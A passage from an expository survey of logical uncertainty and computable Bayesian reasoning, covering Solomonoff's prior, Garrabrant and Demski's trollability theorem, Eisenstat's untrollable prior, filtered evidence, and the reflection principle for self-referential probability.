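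Anyone who wants limit-computable probabilities thus has to choose between coherence and certainty about every true universal law. If she keeps coherence, she will doubt some true laws forever. PA proves none of the laws she doubts, because a coherent reasoner is certain of PA's theorems. Logical inductors and Demski's random-theory prior are examples of this option. If she insists on certainty about every true law, she loses full coherence and, if she keeps the third requirement, disbelieves some true Π2 sentences. A crude example is an algorithm that gives each Π1 sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, gives the negation the opposite value, and gives everything else 0. It meets the first three requirements but gives 0 to both the twin prime conjecture and its negation. Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition and avoid this choice by giving up limit-computability.

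Doubting some laws seems better than giving a true sentence probability 0. Conditioning can never raise a probability of 0, but a reasoner who gives L a probability of 1% can still come to accept it by conditioning on a stronger axiom that she later finds convincing.

### Solomonoff's prior and its approximations

For predicting data, Putnam's argument excludes only computable rules, and a limit-computable rule can do better. The best-known example is Solomonoff's prior, which is defined by feeding random binary digits as a program to a universal machine, one that can run any program. The prior probability of a string is roughly the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. A given 20-digit program comes up with probability 1/2^20, so if it prints the true sequence, every beginning of that sequence has a prior probability of at least 1/2^20. Each time the correct next digit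 gets 50% or less, the probability of the sequence so far is at least halved. This can happen at most 20 times, whereas in Putnam's construction it happens at every step.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the computable processes this approach covers include essentially any conceivable natural environment. But no algorithm can compute the predictions, because Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence on which they fail at every step. One can approximate the prior from below by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight once its output appears. A prediction, though, is a ratio of two such values, so its approximations can both rise and fall, and it is only limit-computable.

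The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers someone who has seen ten 0s. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that fits prints 0s forever. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, a program that switches to 1s after ten 0s may be shorter. Defenders of Solomonoff's approach have a standard answer to each difficulty:

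- Different versions of the prior agree in the long run. Each universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed set of extra instructions, so the versions rule out the same things, and a general theorem then makes their predictions converge.
- Real reasoners can use computable approximations to the prior.

Neth argues that the two answers are incompatible, because computable approximations need not converge with one another. By Putnam's construction, any computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and another computable prior can give that sequence probability 1/2. Laplace's formula, a crude stand-in for such an approximation, illustrates the effect. After the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, someone who uses the formula gives a 50% probability to the next digit being 0. Someone who began with half her probability on the alternating law and half on Laplace's formula gives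 it 99.6%. If the digits keep alternating, their predictions will never converge, however much data they see.

So defenders of Solomonoff's approach must either give up universal convergence, which leaves their predictions dependent on an arbitrary choice of language, or accept that the prior is uncomputable and cannot guide anyone. Neth concludes that it does not provide a universal prior for science or artificial intelligence.

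Putnam's construction also defeats a learner that spends more computing time as the data accumulate, if it follows a fixed schedule, because such a learner is still an algorithm. A sufficiently slow computable rule can still learn every sequence that programs within a given time limit print, and none of those programs can produce the sequence that defeats it. Such a rule is not universal, but many Bayesians never expected universality. *Solomonoff induction* describes an "establishment view" on which a prior expresses inductive assumptions that have no absolute justification. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* quotes Tom Sterkenburg's verdict that "Putnam's argument stands" despite attempts to use Solomonoff's prior to get around the diagonal argument.

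### Bayesians who are algorithms

Another response is to make computability part of the Bayesian theory. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) proposes studying reasoners whose probabilities an algorithm can compute, with no set limit on time or memory. The proposal rests on the principle that "ought" implies "can", so no real person or machine is irrational for breaking a Bayesian rule that no algorithm can satisfy. Lopez-Wild presents this as a middle course between theories of ideal reasoners, under which everyone is irrational, and theories of bounded rationality, whose standards vary with each person's abilities.

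The ordinary addition rule for probabilities covers finitely many alternatives. Lopez-Wild's main theorem shows that, in a broad class of settings, computable probabilities must also obey it for infinite lists of alternatives. The probability that every toss lands tails must then equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n tosses all land tails. So if this law has a positive prior probability, conditioning on a long enough unbroken run of tails brings its probability as close to 1 as one likes.

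This does not contradict Sawin and Demski's theorem, because the probabilities here are assigned to sets of possible data streams, not to sentences. "The 10^100th digit of pi is 7" is either true for every stream or false for every stream, so it corresponds to the set of all streams or to the empty set and gets probability 1 or 0. In this sense the reasoner is still logically omniscient, even though her computing power is limited.

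Within those bounds, the programme has produced detailed results about learning. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) defends computable probability as a model of realistic Bayesians and connects it with *algorithmic randomness*, the study of what makes an individual data stream typical by computable standards. Classical convergence theorems, like Gaifman and Snir's, allow exceptions with prior probability 0, and algorithmic randomness helps identify those exceptions.

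*Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (2025), by the same three authors, applies this idea to unknown quantities such as the bias of a coin. A bias is *Schnorr random* if no algorithm can describe a series of regions of possible biases that all contain it, where the nth region has a computable prior probability of at most 1/2^n. The authors prove, under conditions that cover coin tossing with any computable prior, that a Bayesian learns the truth whenever the true bias is Schnorr random. Learning the truth here means that her probability that the bias lies in a region approaches 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, for every open region that an algorithm can list and whose prior probability it can compute.

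A fair coin is one case that this leaves out. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior over all biases from 0 to 1. As she tosses the coin, nearly all her probability concentrates near 1/2. But she gave a bias of exactly 1/2 probability 0 at the start, and updating never raises it, so she stays certain of the false claim that the coin is not exactly fair. The value 1/2 is not Schnorr random, because an algorithm can surround it with ever narrower intervals. The same is true of every other computable bias, and these are the values that a precise law would specify. She can reserve some prior probability for 1/2, but Putnam's construction, applied to the binary digits of the bias, then produces another computable bias to which her new prior gives probability 0.

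Whether two reasoners come to agree also depends on which data streams they rule out. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando proves that two computable Bayesians who agree on which data streams are random will almost surely come to give nearly the same probabilities, for all but one of the main definitions of randomness. The two reasoners who saw alternating digits fail this condition, because the alternating stream is random for the one who gave it probability 1/2 but not for the one who uses Laplace's formula. "Random" here has the technical sense that the stream passes all of a reasoner's tests for randomness.

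In such theorems, "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the reasoner's own prior. Bayesians are therefore certain that they will succeed even on some problems where they fail for *topologically typical* data streams, which the philosopher Gordon Belot considers a kind of pride. Roughly, a set of streams is typical if a player who takes turns with an opponent in adding finite runs of data can always force the stream into the set. For instance, streams in which the share of 1s never settles are typical, even though a fair coin has probability 0 of producing one, because the player can keep adding long runs of 1s and then of 0s. In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) identifies several classes of problems in which Bayesians do reach the truth on typical streams, but finds that they do not always do so once the problems are complex enough. Huttegger and colleagues extend a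 similar result of David Freedman's. When each observation has infinitely many possible values, the combinations of prior and true distribution for which a Bayesian fails to converge to the truth are topologically typical.

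## Updating on proofs that someone else selects

Theorems are proved in an order that someone chooses, unlike the results of coin flips. The order makes no difference to a reasoner who is coherent relative to PA, since she is already certain of every theorem. A reasoner with computable probabilities still has theorems to learn, and the order can matter a great deal. Abram Demski published a proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, that someone who tells her only true theorems can repeatedly push her confidence in an unsettled statement as high or as low as they like. Demski calls such a reasoner *trollable*, and the person who picks the theorems is the troll.

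Five requirements therefore conflict:

- An algorithm can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- They are *propositionally coherent*, which means that they obey the probability axioms relative to truth tables alone.
- They are non-dogmatic in two senses. No theorem of PA has probability 0, and no sentence that PA leaves undecided has probability 0 or 1.
- She changes them only by conditioning on theorems as she learns them.
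- No selection of theorems can push her probability for an undecided sentence up and down without limit.

### Ten theorems against Goldbach's conjecture

The coin-toss assignment, which treats every sentence not built with "and", "or", "not" or "if" as a separate fair coin, meets the first three requirements. A reasoner who uses it gives probability 1/2 to Goldbach's conjecture (x) and 1/2 to the theorem that there are infinitely many primes (t). Suppose someone proves to her that x implies t. The proof is trivial, because every statement implies a theorem, but she has not yet learned that t is true. She rules out the case where x is true and t is false. Three equally probable cases remain, and x is true in only one of them, so her probability for Goldbach's conjecture falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

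Repeating the trick with a second theorem, such as "every number above 1 has a prime factor", lowers her probability for Goldbach's conjecture to 1/5. After ten theorems, her odds for the conjecture are 1 to 1,024.

She has learned nothing that counts against the conjecture. If someone proves the ten theorems themselves to her, her probability returns to 1/2, because each theorem entails the matching implication. But the troll may have announced a hundred more implications by then.

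### Why a suitable theorem always exists

The trick worked so well here because t had a probability of only 1/2 given x. Garrabrant's argument shows that, for any sentence x that PA leaves undecided, a troll can find such a theorem against any reasoner who meets the first three requirements.

1. Suppose that P(t | x) were above 1/2 for every theorem t.
2. If r is a refutable sentence, then "not r" is a theorem, so P(not r | x) would be above 1/2 and P(r | x) would be below 1/2.
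3. An algorithm could then compute P(s | x) for any sentence s and compare it with 1/2. This would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.
4. So some theorem t has P(t | x) of at most 1/2.

(An algorithm that only approximates P cannot always tell whether a value is exactly 1/2. The argument still works with a gap. Some theorem t must have a probability below 0.6 given x, and some theorem u must have a probability below 0.6 given "x and t". The theorem "t and u" then has a probability below 0.36 given x.)

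The troll now announces "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This excludes the cases where x is true and t is false, and no cases where x is false. The odds of x were P(x)/P(not x), and they become

P(x and t)/P(not x) = P(t | x) × P(x)/P(not x).

Since P(t | x) is at most 1/2, the odds of x fall by at least half. The reasoner's new probabilities are still computable, propositionally coherent and non-dogmatic, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the step. After ten steps, even odds have fallen to 1 to 1,024 or lower. Any theorem with P(t | x) below 1 would lower the probability of x, and the cutoff at 1/2 is needed only to guarantee that it falls quickly.

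To raise the probability of x, the troll uses the same method on its negation. He finds a theorem t with P(t | not x) of at most 1/2 and announces "not x implies t". This at least halves the odds of "not x", so it at least doubles the odds of x. He can alternate between the two methods to keep her probability for x swinging forever between values near 0 and near 1. He can also mix these announcements into whatever else she is learning, so she may eventually learn every theorem of PA and never settle on a probability for x.

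A troll can also mislead a reasoner about sentences that PA decides. Even if the 10^100th digit of pi is not 7, the troll can raise her probability that it is 7 above 99.9%, and she will remain misled until someone does the calculation or proves enough other theorems to her.

Demski also proved a version for a reasoner who conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t, and whose probabilities respect a decidable logic of provability. Each step then halves her odds of "PA does not refute x", so the troll can push her probability of x down if she is unsure whether PA refutes x, and up if she is unsure whether PA proves x.

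### Predicting the troll does not help

Demski showed that a reasoner cannot protect herself by predicting what the troll will say next, even if the troll is very predictable. The idea behind this defence is that an announcement she already expects should hardly affect her.

Suppose the troll does not search for suitable theorems at all. He works through every theorem of PA in a fixed order, t1, t2, t3 and so on, and announces that x implies each one. After n announcements the odds of x are

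P(x and t1 and ... and tn)/P(not x).

The numerator can never rise. Suppose it approached some limit c above 0. At some stage N it would be below 1.1 × c, and adding any further theorem could not take it below c. Given x and the first N theorems, every theorem of PA would then have a probability above 1/1.1, or about 91%, and every refutable sentence would have a probability below 9%. An algorithm could use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. The limit is therefore 0, and the odds of x also fall towards 0.

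This argument holds even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll and knows his method exactly. She can defend herself by proving the theorems before he gets to them, since she learns nothing from "x implies t" once she has proved t. But she has to choose what to prove independently of his announcements, because if she proves whatever she expects him to mention next, he is still selecting her theorems.

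### Bad luck in place of an adversary

Demski worried mainly that mathematicians might do the same thing to themselves without a troll, because a reasoner who proves her own theorems must also prove them in some order. Someone investigating a conjecture naturally derives consequences from it, and some may be theorems she has not yet recognised as such. Each one she doubts will count against the conjecture.

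Doubting an assumption because it has an implausible consequence is often sensible. The axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But a reasoner who doubts assumptions for this reason will also do so when the implausible consequence is in fact a theorem, and she cannot always tell which consequences are theorems.

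Even the proofs someone meets in a natural course of study can change her probabilities a lot. Suppose she gives 50% to each of ten claims and treats them as independent. She then learns that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on up to the tenth. Of the 1,024 combinations of true and false, only 11 remain, all equally probable. The first claim is true in one of them and the tenth is true in ten, so she now gives them 9% and 91%. If she had started with 70% on each claim, she would now give the tenth 99.99%. Stronger claims should be less probable than weaker ones, but she has become nearly certain of the tenth claim merely by noticing how the claims are connected. If she notices such a chain early, she may hold an extreme opinion for a long time before other theorems correct it.

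Demski asked whether a reasoner could avoid misleading herself by following some principles for choosing what to prove next. He considered the result worrying but not fatal, and hoped that beliefs might still converge for a broad class of orders of proof. Demski and Garrabrant later wrote that starting from a prior and updating on whatever one proves does not seem to capture mathematical intuition very well, unless one restricts the subject matter and designs a sensible prior for it. They attribute this to the consequences of a set of beliefs eventually exceeding what any reasoner can work out, so that computable beliefs about logic always leave something out.

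A reasoner can avoid the conflict in several ways. One who is coherent relative to PA avoids it because she gives every theorem t probability 1 given x, but no algorithm can compute her probabilities. Logical inductors have computable probabilities that converge, but they do not update by conditioning on theorems. A reasoner who wants both computable probabilities and conditioning can try to condition on something more informative than the theorem.

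### Conditioning on the announcement

The standard Bayesian response to selective evidence is to condition on the fact that someone said something, not just on what they said. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) explains the difference with the Monty Hall puzzle. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If she conditions only on "the car is not behind door 3", she gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

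But suppose the host always opens a door that she did not pick and that has a goat behind it, and chooses at random if he has two such doors. If the car is behind door 1, he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He therefore opens door 3 with probability 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/2. Given that he does, the car is behind door 2 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so she should switch.

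The contestant's simpler method uses a "naive space", which contains only the three places where the car might be. The better method uses a "sophisticated space", which also includes the host's *protocol*, his rule for deciding what to reveal. The naive method gives the right answer if an announcement is equally likely in every situation where it would be true, a condition called *coarsening at random*. The host breaks this condition, and so does a troll, who announces "x implies t" because of the effect it will have.

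### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

In 2018 Sam Eisenstat applied this idea to mathematics, in a result listed in MIRI's *February 2018 Newsletter* (2018) and explained in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. His construction, like Demski's random-theory prior, draws sentences one after another, and P(A) is the probability that A eventually appears. Each sentence s has a fixed positive weight μ(s), and the weights add up to 1. Eisenstat made two changes. He discards a sentence only if truth tables alone show that it contradicts the earlier ones. This check may take exponential time, but it always ends, unlike Demski's check for consistency in full logic.

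The other change was to treat the sequence as the order in which someone announces proofs. If the fifth announcement is "x implies t", the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is 'x implies t'". She learns both that x implies t and that it was announced fifth.

An algorithm can compute these probabilities because it only needs to examine a limited number of draws. Suppose that x and "not x" each have a weight of 1%. As long as neither has appeared, at least one of them is still allowed, so each draw has at least a 1% chance of producing one of them. The chance that neither has appeared after 1,000 draws is below 0.01%, so an algorithm can estimate P(x) closely from the first 1,000 draws.

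The weights also set limits that no troll can cross. Suppose that the announcements so far neither imply x nor exclude it by truth tables. The next sentence in the sequence could be x, and the chance of this is at least μ(x). It could also be "not x", with a chance of at least μ(not x). So

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x).

With weights of 1%, Eisenstat's reasoner keeps her probability for x between 1% and 99% until the announcements settle it. When the troll announces "x implies t", she can no longer draw some sentences, such as "x and not t", but she can still draw x with at least its original weight. A reasoner who conditioned on the theorems themselves could start at even odds and fall below 1% after seven of the troll's announcements.

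This does not contradict Garrabrant's theorem, because she does not meet the fourth requirement. She conditions on extra information, the position of a sentence in a sequence of announcements.

### Why the order stops mattering

Eisenstat also proved that her probability for every sentence converges, whereas bounds of 1% and 99% alone would allow it to swing between 2% and 98% forever. The limit depends only on which sentences the speaker eventually announces, not on their order.

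If the announcements eventually settle x, the limit is 0 or 1. Otherwise, suppose again that x has a weight of 1%, and choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and "not x" and has at least 99.99% of the total weight.

1. Sentences outside the set have a total weight of at most 0.01%, so while x is unsettled, the next draw is at least 100 times as likely to be x as to be any sentence outside the set. With a probability of more than 99%, the draws therefore settle x before they produce an outside sentence.
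2. A finite set of sentences has only finitely many combinations of truth and falsity. Each announcement either rules out some of these combinations or leaves them as they were. After some announcement, the speaker has ruled out every combination that he will ever rule out.
3. From then on, draws from within the set follow the same weights and the same restrictions, whatever else he announces. Her probability for x can therefore change only through the outside sentences, which matter less than 1% of the time.

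A large enough set makes the remaining changes in her probability as small as one likes, so it converges. If another speaker announces the same sentences in a different order, his announcements eventually rule out the same combinations, so by the same argument her probability converges to the same limit.

If the speaker eventually announces every theorem of PA, the listener's limiting probabilities are coherent relative to PA. No computable probabilities can be coherent in this sense, so the limit is uncomputable, although her probabilities at each stage are computable. The result holds even if the speaker chooses his announcements adversarially, although the listener reasons as if he chose them at random.

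### Weak bounds and unlearned patterns

The limits on each probability protect only a few sentences well. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more, and at most a million can have a weight of one in a million or more. For all the others, the limits allow probabilities below one in a million. If weights halve with each additional symbol, a sentence of a hundred symbols may have a weight below 1 in 10^30. The limits therefore let a troll move the probabilities of most sentences a long way, but the probabilities converge, so he cannot keep causing large swings forever.

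One critic found it especially odd that the protection varies among sentences that seem alike. The instances of Goldbach's conjecture for 4, 6, 8 and so on are all claims of the same kind, but their weights must shrink towards 0 as the numbers grow. The first few instances therefore get much more protection than the rest, for reasons unrelated to arithmetic.

The reasoner also learns little from patterns in what the speaker announces. Suppose he announces that 4 is the sum of two primes, then 6, and so on up to a million. In a truth table, the claim about the next even number is a separate sentence with no connection to these, so they give her little reason to expect it to be true. She does not learn the speaker's habits either. If he has announced only theorems about prime numbers for years, she still expects his next sentence to be drawn according to the original weights, restricted only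 by what he has already said.

Mathematicians often treat failed attempts as evidence. Computer scientists have long thought it unlikely that P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. One reason is that many ways it could have been true have turned out not to work. Ordinary conditioning works the same way, since ruling out some of the ways x could be true lowers the probability of x, and a troll exploits this effect. Eisenstat's prior limits the troll's influence by making x depend much less on such discoveries, but it therefore also loses some of the legitimate evidence they provide.

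*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* attempted to let the prior learn hidden patterns. Consistency by truth tables is one example of a rule that an algorithm can check on a list of sentences. Another is "nothing on the list contradicts the output of this program", which expresses trust in the program. The paper proposes drawing many such rules at random and discarding those that take too long, reject the theorems announced so far, or reject both a sentence and its negation. If the remaining rules disagree about the next sentence, their weights determine the chance of each answer, and the rules that disagree with the chosen answer are dropped. As more theorems are announced, wrong rules should disappear and correct ones remain.

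Such a reasoner could be uncertain about a very complicated truth-table formula, which Eisenstat's original prior does not allow. But the author gave only informal arguments for the main properties and soon found a difficulty. Some sensible rules can reach a point where they allow neither a sentence nor its negation. The method then discards them, so a reasoner who looks far enough ahead expects that even a rule that has always held will eventually fail. The proposal also fits poorly with predictions about timing, because it relies on x or "not x" turning up within a known time, and someone might reasonably expect neither to appear for a very long time.

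### Trusting an honest speaker

Selective evidence is also a problem outside mathematics. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He has to tell the truth, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. A buyer who cannot inspect the box has to consider what else the arguer would have mentioned and what he may have left out.

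For example, a listener thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time. A speaker tosses it ten times and tells her about four of the tosses, all of which landed heads. If he picked those four without regard to the results, they favor bias by 0.9^4 to 0.5^4, or about 10 to 1, and her probability that the coin is biased should rise to 91%. If he always reports four heads when he has them, he could make this report about 83% of the time with a fair coin and almost always with a biased one, so her probability should rise to only about 55%.

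In 2020 Demski argued that this approach has limits of its own when the listener must be computable. He considered a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another and who distinguishes "X" from "the speaker claims X at time n". He argued that she cannot meet four requirements together:

- An algorithm can compute her beliefs.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, which means only that P(X) + P(not X) is never more than 1.
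- She trusts the speaker, so that P(X | the speaker claims X at time n) = 1 whenever she thinks the claim possible.
- She has a rich hypothesis space, which gives positive probability to the speaker working through any list of sentences that an algorithm can produce.

Demski labelled this a theorem or conjecture and sketched a proof. The proof needs only one hypothesis from the rich space, that the speaker is listing all the theorems of PA in a particular order.

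1. Suppose the speaker does exactly this. Each correct prediction takes probability away from hypotheses that predicted something else. After finitely many claims, the listener gives more than 90% to his continuing with the list.
2. Every theorem of PA is somewhere on the list. For each theorem T, she therefore gives more than 90% to his claiming T at a certain time.
3. Since she trusts him, she must also give T more than 90%.
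4. Minimal consistency then keeps every refutable sentence below 10%, because its negation is a theorem. No computable assignment can divide the two kinds of sentence in this way.

Demski's own sketch uses a cutoff of 50%. The wider gap makes it easier to see that approximate probabilities are enough and that a little distrust does not help. If she gave every claim a probability of 95% on hearing it, and were 95% sure that he would continue with the list, she would still have to give every theorem at least 90%.

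The speaker in this argument follows a simple program and need not be devious. The listener can follow his list one step at a time, and may find it easy to predict his next sentence. The difficulty is that trusting him forces her to have opinions now about everything he will eventually say, including claims he may not reach for a trillion years.

Some readers objected that the result therefore has little to do with selective evidence. They thought the problem came from assuming that a listener can work out all the consequences of a model of the speaker, whether or not the speaker is honest. Demski replied that Bayesian belief does not allow the distinction they wanted to draw, because anything a hypothesis implies has probability 1 given that hypothesis immediately, not once someone has had time to work it out. He agreed, though, that as research the argument is better understood as showing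 how hard it would be to give Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn.

Eisenstat's reasoner avoids the conflict by giving up the fourth requirement. Random draws from fixed weights have probability 0 of following one particular list of all PA's theorems, because the weights of the sentences on it shrink towards 0. So she will never suspect that the speaker is following such a list, however long he does so. An ideal Bayesian can give up computability and keep the other three requirements. A listener could also distrust claims too complicated for her to check, but she would then have to reject some theorems that an honest speaker proves.

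*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski, offers a more practical example. Two political camps each have some reliable and some unreliable sources, and a reader who comes to believe one camp will find most of its sources credible and most of the other camp's not. The reply asserts that forming rational opinions from such sources is numerically intractable and sometimes impossible to compute, but it contains no proof, and a commenter asked for a precise statement of the result. Other commenters pointed out that readers can often read the law or court ruling itself instead of relying on the news, much as a mathematician can check a theorem herself instead of relying on what a speaker chose to tell her.

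The orthodox Bayesian reply to all these cases is that conditioning works if the reasoner includes the speaker's protocol among the things she is uncertain about. If she thinks he may be selecting theorems to mislead her, she should give that hypothesis some probability and let his announcements confirm or refute it. *Updating Probabilities* accepts that conditioning gives the right answer in this larger space of possibilities, but notes that in practice the necessary probabilities may be unclear and the space may be very large. One example is the Judy Benjamin puzzle, in which a lost soldier receives a radio message from headquarters. Only four possibilities matter for her location, but to model the protocol she would have to consider everything headquarters might have said and when it would have said it. People may also realise only afterwards that they needed to consider the protocol.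 Demski's listener also cannot compute consistent opinions about everything an honest speaker will say, even if his protocol is very simple and she has identified it correctly.

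## Sentences about one's own probabilities

A reasoner can also have opinions about her own opinions, for instance about whether she is more than 90% sure of Goldbach's conjecture. Some sentences of this kind cause trouble even for someone with unlimited computing power. The best-known example, often called the probabilistic liar, is the sentence G:

"My probability for G is below one half."

To write G in arithmetic, one adds a symbol P for the reasoner's probabilities to the language of PA and codes every sentence as a number. Gödel's method of self-reference then produces a sentence G for which PA proves

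G if and only if P(G) < 1/2.

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, shows that three requirements conflict:

- The reasoner's language can express claims about her own probabilities.
- Her probabilities are coherent relative to PA.
- She knows them exactly. If "P(A) < r" is true, she gives that claim probability 1, and if it is false, she gives it 0.

There are two cases:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. She is then certain that it is below 1/2. PA proves that this claim is equivalent to G, so by coherence P(G) is 1.
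2. Suppose P(G) is 1/2 or more. She is then certain that it is not below 1/2, and therefore certain that G is false. So P(G) is 0.

Both cases lead to a contradiction. The argument uses only two properties of coherent probabilities, that provably equivalent sentences have the same probability and that if a sentence has probability 1, its negation has probability 0.

### Alice's promotion

The same problem can arise without any logical coding. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. Alice cannot fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion exactly if her probability of getting it is below 1/2. If she knows this and knows what her probability is, no probability is stable. In an example from Jennifer Carr, a yoga student will manage a handstand exactly if she is at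 least 50% confident that she will. Either certainty of success or certainty of failure would be stable, and nothing in the example favors one over the other.

Public forecasts can also have this structure if people react to them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that would approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language and forecast the effects of releasing its own answers.

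Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational Alice would not believe what she has heard about her boss's rule. Disbelieving the rule may work for Alice, but a reasoner who doubted the equivalence between G and "P(G) < 1/2" would no longer be coherent relative to PA, because PA proves that equivalence.

One could instead drop the first requirement and keep such sentences out of the language, for example by arranging languages in levels, each of which can mention only the probabilities of sentences from lower levels. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that this also excludes harmless claims about all sentences at once, such as "Annie is certain that Billy is unsure of something". One also cannot always recognise a troublesome sentence by its form. Suppose a candidate named Smith remarks, "I don't have high credence in anything that the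 next prime minister says today." If Smith wins the election, he was unknowingly talking about his own remark.

### Knowing a probability to within any margin

In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász kept the first two requirements and weakened the third. Their *reflection principle* applies to every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

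if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

Both inequalities are strict. If the reasoner's probability for A is 0.37, she is certain that it lies between 0.36 and 0.38, and also between 0.3699 and 0.3701, but she may be unsure whether it is exactly 0.37. So she cannot be wrong about her own probabilities by any measurable amount. If she gives any positive probability to "P(A) is at least a and at most b", the claim is true. If P(A) were below a, for instance, she would be certain of that and would give the claim probability 0.

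The principle forces P(G) to be 1/2. If P(G) were 0.4, she would be certain that it lay between 0.3 and 0.5, and so certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1. If it were 0.6, she would be certain that it lay between 0.5 and 0.7, and so certain that G was false, which would make P(G) equal to 0. The same reasoning excludes every other value.

The contradiction disappears if P(G) is exactly 1/2. She is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but she cannot work out from any such interval which side of 1/2 it is on. She gives 50% probability to G, the sentence that P(G) is below 1/2, and 50% to P(G) being 1/2 or more. Anyone else who knows that P(G) is exactly 1/2 can see that G is false, but she cannot be certain of that value, because she would then have to give G probability 0.

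MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define truth for its own sentences can still describe their probabilities this well. The probabilities that logical inductors assign to sentences like G change over time and also approach 1/2.

### Why such an assignment exists

It can be proved that some assignment satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences together, and the idea of the proof is easiest to see for G alone. If the reasoner is told her current probability for G and takes the figure as exact, her new probability is 1 when the old one was below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the two are never equal. Under the reflection principle, if the old probability is 1/2, she learns only that it is extremely close to 1/2. Her new probability for G can then be anything from 0 to 1, including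 1/2, so the two can match.

The full proof applies this idea to every sentence:

1. Take the set of all assignments for the extended language that are coherent relative to PA. This set is *convex*, which means that any weighted average of two of its members is also a member. It is also *compact*, so any endless series of members has a subseries that closes in on some member.
2. For each assignment P in the set, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(A) < b". Let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to everything on this list. At least one such assignment exists. To find it, interpret the symbol P as this very assignment in the standard model of PA, and give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true. The set f(P) is also convex.
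3. Suppose that a series of assignments P1, P2, P3 and so on approaches P. Suppose also that Q1 is in f(P1), Q2 is in f(P2) and so on, and that these approach Q. Then Q is in f(P). If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, the values in the series eventually do too. From then on, each Q in the series gives that claim probability 1, so the limit does as well.
4. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem states that, under these conditions, some assignment P belongs to its own set f(P). It therefore gives probability 1 to every true statement on its own list, as the reflection principle requires.

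The strict inequalities matter in the third step. The claim "P(A) is at least 1/2" is true if P(A) is exactly 0.5, but false for every value in the sequence 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999, ..., which approaches 0.5 from below.

The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but does not give a way to find one. No algorithm can compute one, because no coherent prior over PA is computable.

### A false certainty

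The remaining gap in self-knowledge is too small to measure, but it can make a reasoner certain of a false claim about her own probabilities. Let K be the sentence "my probability for K is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reflection principle would make her certain that it is below 1, which is K itself, so P(K) would be 1. This is a contradiction, so P(K) must be 1, and K is false.

She is also certain that P(K) is above 0.9, 0.99, and every other fraction less than 1. So she is certain that P(K) falls short of 1 by more than 1/n for some number n, but for each particular n she gives probability 0 to the shortfall being more than 1/n. This violates the Gaifman condition, and Campbell-Moore criticises the 2013 construction for violating it badly. In the worlds she considers possible, the shortfall is 1 divided by one of the extra numbers larger than every ordinary number.

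She cannot trust the reflection principle either. Let R be the claim that her probabilities are coherent and satisfy the principle. The argument about K can be carried out within PA, so PA proves that if R is true, then P(K) is 1 and K is false. But she is certain of K, so she must give R probability 0.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* reports this impossibility. The post came from an attempt to build a reasoner who starts with some confidence in her own reflection principle and gains more by repeated conditioning. The plan fails because R must start with probability 0. The post also reports, without proof, that an assignment can satisfy the principle and be certain of its own coherence. A reasoner with such an assignment still gives R probability 0, so she must be certain that she violates the reflection principle, even though she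 satisfies it. Commenters discussed whether she could trust a version of the principle that allows a small fixed margin of error, but did not settle the question.

Theories of truth face a related choice. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes a conflict between Factivity, the principle that whatever is true according to a theory is in fact the case, and Necessitation, the rule that whatever one can prove counts as true. Some theories drop Factivity and others drop Necessitation. With "has probability 1" in place of "is true", the 2013 construction keeps Necessitation, because every theorem has probability 1, but gives up Factivity, because K has probability 1 and is false.

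### Caie's argument for incoherence

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie proposed giving up the requirement of coherence instead. He argued that the conflict between the two requirements is itself a reason to doubt that rational people must be coherent. The reflection principle weakens this argument, because a coherent reasoner can still know her own probabilities to any desired precision. His other argument concerns accuracy.

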